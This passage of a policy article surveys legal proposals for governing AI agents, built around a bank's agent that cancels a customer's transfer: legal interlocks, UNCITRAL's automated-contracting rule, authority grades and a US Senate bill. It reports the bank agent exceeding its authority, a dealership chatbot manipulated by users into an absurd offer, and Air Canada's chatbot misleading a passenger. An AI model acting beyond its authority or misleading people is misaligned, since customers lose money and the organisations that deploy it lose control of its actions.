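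*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, makes a more ambitious proposal. It would register every AI system and link it to an identified legal person and to machine-readable documents defining what the system may do. Software called a "legal interlock" would check each covered action against those documents before the agent took it, and block the action if it was not allowed. If the bank's documents had barred its agent from cancelling large transfers, the interlock would have blocked the cancellation and prevented the loss of the house. If they had permitted such cancellations, the interlock would not have stopped the mistake, because it checks the agent's authority and not whether the customer is a fraudster. The main drawback is that organisations would need compatible registries, documents and software before their agents could deal with one another.

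Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors would instead build legal compliance into the agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises their proposal that agents for high-stakes uses should refuse illegal actions, even ones that would serve the user's goals, and seek help in difficult cases. The bank's agent might then have asked an employee before cancelling the transfer. But it would have had to interpret Article 22, and even lawyers have not settled how that article applies to agents. An agent that asked for help whenever the law was unclear would do so very often.

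### Who is bound by an agent's unexpected contract?

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. According to Reed and colleagues, the Model Law makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

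The rule works well for obvious mistakes. Hacker and Holweg mention a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot that users manipulated into agreeing to an absurd offer. A buyer who has tricked a chatbot knows that the dealer didn't intend the deal, so the dealer shouldn't have to honour it. The rule is harder to apply when another agent accepts the offer, because someone must then decide what that agent's user should have realised.

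For the bank's customer, the rule would at most confirm that the bank can't disown the cancellation as its agent's mistake, since she couldn't have known the agent was malfunctioning. This would add little, because data protection authorities already treat the bank as responsible. The model law allocates responsibility once an agent has acted, and doesn't try to prevent the action. Its main drawback is that businesses must honour many contracts they didn't want or foresee.

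Hacker and Holweg propose that the EU adopt a similar rule, under which a contract doesn't fail merely because no human reviewed the agent's action. They would combine it with an "authority traffic light". A business would choose from standard grades of authority for its agent and display the grade to people as a colour and to other agents as machine-readable data. The other party could rely on anything the agent did within that grade. In the bank example, the fraud register could have rejected the report automatically, but only if the bank had chosen a grade that didn't allow its agent to accuse anyone.

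The traffic light could also weaken consumer protection. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. Hacker and Holweg suggest that under their system the chatbot could have displayed that it had no authority to grant rebates, which would have made any promise of one void. The passenger would then have lost the case. Companies would have a strong reason to mark their agents as unauthorised to promise anything that favours the customer, and few customers would study the colours. Legislators could limit this by keeping companies liable for misleading information, whatever colour the agent displays.

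### A US bill on consumers' agents

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, deals specifically with agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents for consumers.

The bill mainly concerns competition. It would let people choose an agent to shop, manage their accounts or post content for them, and large online platforms would have to give that agent access on the same terms as the user. The June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove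 those that break the rules.

The bill would also give agents duties to their users similar to a trustee's. They would have to follow instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of their actions. Senator Mark Warner (2026) adds in a summary of the June draft that an agent must give its user these records and may not pass on its authority without the user's express consent.

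None of this would apply to the bank's agent, because it works for the bank. If the customer had used her own agent to send the deposit, its records might have helped her prove what the money was for. Senator Mark Warner has separately written to the Treasury Secretary to encourage rules on agents in financial services. Such rules would be more relevant to her case.

The bill's main drawback may be weaker security. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that mandatory access would give attackers more ways into platforms. The bill also doesn't specify who pays when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. Europe has much the same gap. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

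The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass the bill by then, Warner or another member will have to introduce it again.

### Filling the gaps in the AI Act

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but leaves providers guessing what it requires. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to answer three questions:

- How can people oversee an autonomous agent?
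- How should a provider manage data that an agent collects continuously and uses in changing contexts?
- What do accuracy and robustness mean for open-ended tasks?

Accuracy is a problem because many of an agent's tasks have no single correct result. For example, an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to issue guidance for developers of the most powerful models, whose duties already apply. These developers need to know which uses of their models in agents count as foreseeable, how to limit the risk of losing control of an agent, and who must deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact.

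Better standards wouldn't have protected the bank's customer, since the Act's strictest duties probably don't cover the bank's agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a longer paper on the same subject, identifies the underlying problem that classifying an agent by its intended purpose can miss its risks, which often appear when someone puts it to a new use or gives it new abilities. The stated purpose of the bank's agent, limiting fraud losses, sounds harmless, but the agent was dangerous because it could also cancel transfers.

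The main drawback of agent-specific standards is delay. The standards are already late, and harder questions could hold them up further. Detailed standards might also encourage box-ticking, which Reed and colleagues already see as a weakness of the Act.

Hacker and Holweg's other two proposals concern companies that turn a general-purpose agent into a high-risk one, for example by using it to screen job applicants. Such a company may become the system's provider and take on all of a provider's duties. However, it may need information that only the developer of the underlying model has, and EU negotiators removed these developers from the duty to cooperate. Hacker and Holweg would restore that duty. They would also make clear that a company can become a provider in this way when it uses a general-purpose agent in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Neither change would affect the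 bank's agent unless it became high-risk. The main burden would fall on model developers, who might have to answer requests from thousands of businesses and reveal commercial secrets.

The table sets out the main proposals. The first two would become binding law if legislators adopted them.

| Proposal | Legal form | When it would operate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible binding law** | | | |
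| AI AGENT Act | US federal bill | Registration before use, records during use, penalties afterwards | In a Senate committee |
| UNCITRAL model law | Model for national statutes | After a disputed transaction | Adopted in 2024, binding only where enacted |
| **Official guidance and recommendations** | | | |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance | Limits before use, approval before risky actions, monitoring afterwards | Current version from May 2026 |
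| Mills Review | Recommendation to the FCA | While agents run | Published in 2026 |
| **Academic and policy ideas** | | | |
| Live supervision (Reed and colleagues) | Changes to regulators' methods and powers | While agents run | Paper from July 2026 |
| Standards and guidance for agents (Gardhouse and Oueslati) | Technical standards and AI Office guidance | Mostly before use | Proposed in May 2026 |
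| Inventory of actions (Nannini and colleagues) | Method of complying with existing law | Before use | Paper from April 2026 |
| Review intervals (Hacker and Holweg) | AI Act amendment or guidance | At set intervals during use | Working paper from April 2026 |
| Banned transactions and traffic light (Hacker and Holweg) | EU contract law, possibly optional | Before a transaction | Working paper from April 2026 |
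| Legal interlock (*Law at the Speed of AI*) | Registry, contracts and software | Before each covered action | Paper from November 2026 |

### The case for leaving the law unchanged

Many of these proposals may be unnecessary if existing law already covers agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, legislators deliberately left agents out of the AI Act. They defined AI systems by what they do so that they wouldn't have to update the definition whenever the technology changed. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) reports that British and EU regulators have also explained how existing consumer, competition, data protection and cybersecurity rules may apply to agents.

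Courts and regulators have also shown little sympathy for organisations that blame their software. Reed and colleagues describe an automated system the Dutch tax authority used, which marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. It would probably also fail if the bank blamed its agent.

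Hacker and Holweg see "no major urgency" for a new category of agents in the AI Act. They consider a special regime for widely used general-purpose agents, which would deal with risks once at the source instead of in every business that uses them. But they think the rules on AI models already cover much of the risk, and that another layer of duties would burden the many small companies that build agents. They would reconsider if agents became more independent of the models they run on.

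Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, thinks liability law needs only small adjustments. For example, courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. He also compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI's mistake to problems medical malpractice law already handles.

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software engineering can solve several of the problems that worry lawyers. An agent usually has to send a request to another computer, which can reject it. This may restrain an agent more strongly than the law restrains a human employee, who can ignore an instruction and face the consequences later. The bank's payment system could have blocked the agent from cancelling a large transfer. But someone has to decide that it should, and a bank that saves money by cancelling suspicious payments quickly may see little reason to. A legal duty would help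 here, even if software enforces it.

Special rules can also become outdated quickly. The AI AGENT Act is written for consumers' agents that enter a platform through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Act doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as if they were the user, although such agents already exist. Reed and colleagues give the British example of the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates services on which users encounter other users' content. The regulator could therefore investigate illegal AI images on the platform X, but not the standalone Grok service that created some of them.

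These are good reasons to avoid a legal definition of "agent" where possible, and the case against a separate agent law is fairly strong. But existing law is better at identifying who is responsible for the cancelled transfer than at preventing the cancellation. The bank's customer could prove that the bank was at fault and still lose the house. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement can work well at the speed and scale at which agents operate, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

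Legislators could address this without mentioning agents, by requiring a bank to ask the customer, or have an employee review the case, before any automated system cancels a large payment. The rule would cover AI agents, older programs with fixed rules and whatever replaces them, so it should remain useful as technology changes. Its main drawback is that it would also slow down simple systems that already work well. Legislators would have to decide how large a payment must be to justify the delay.
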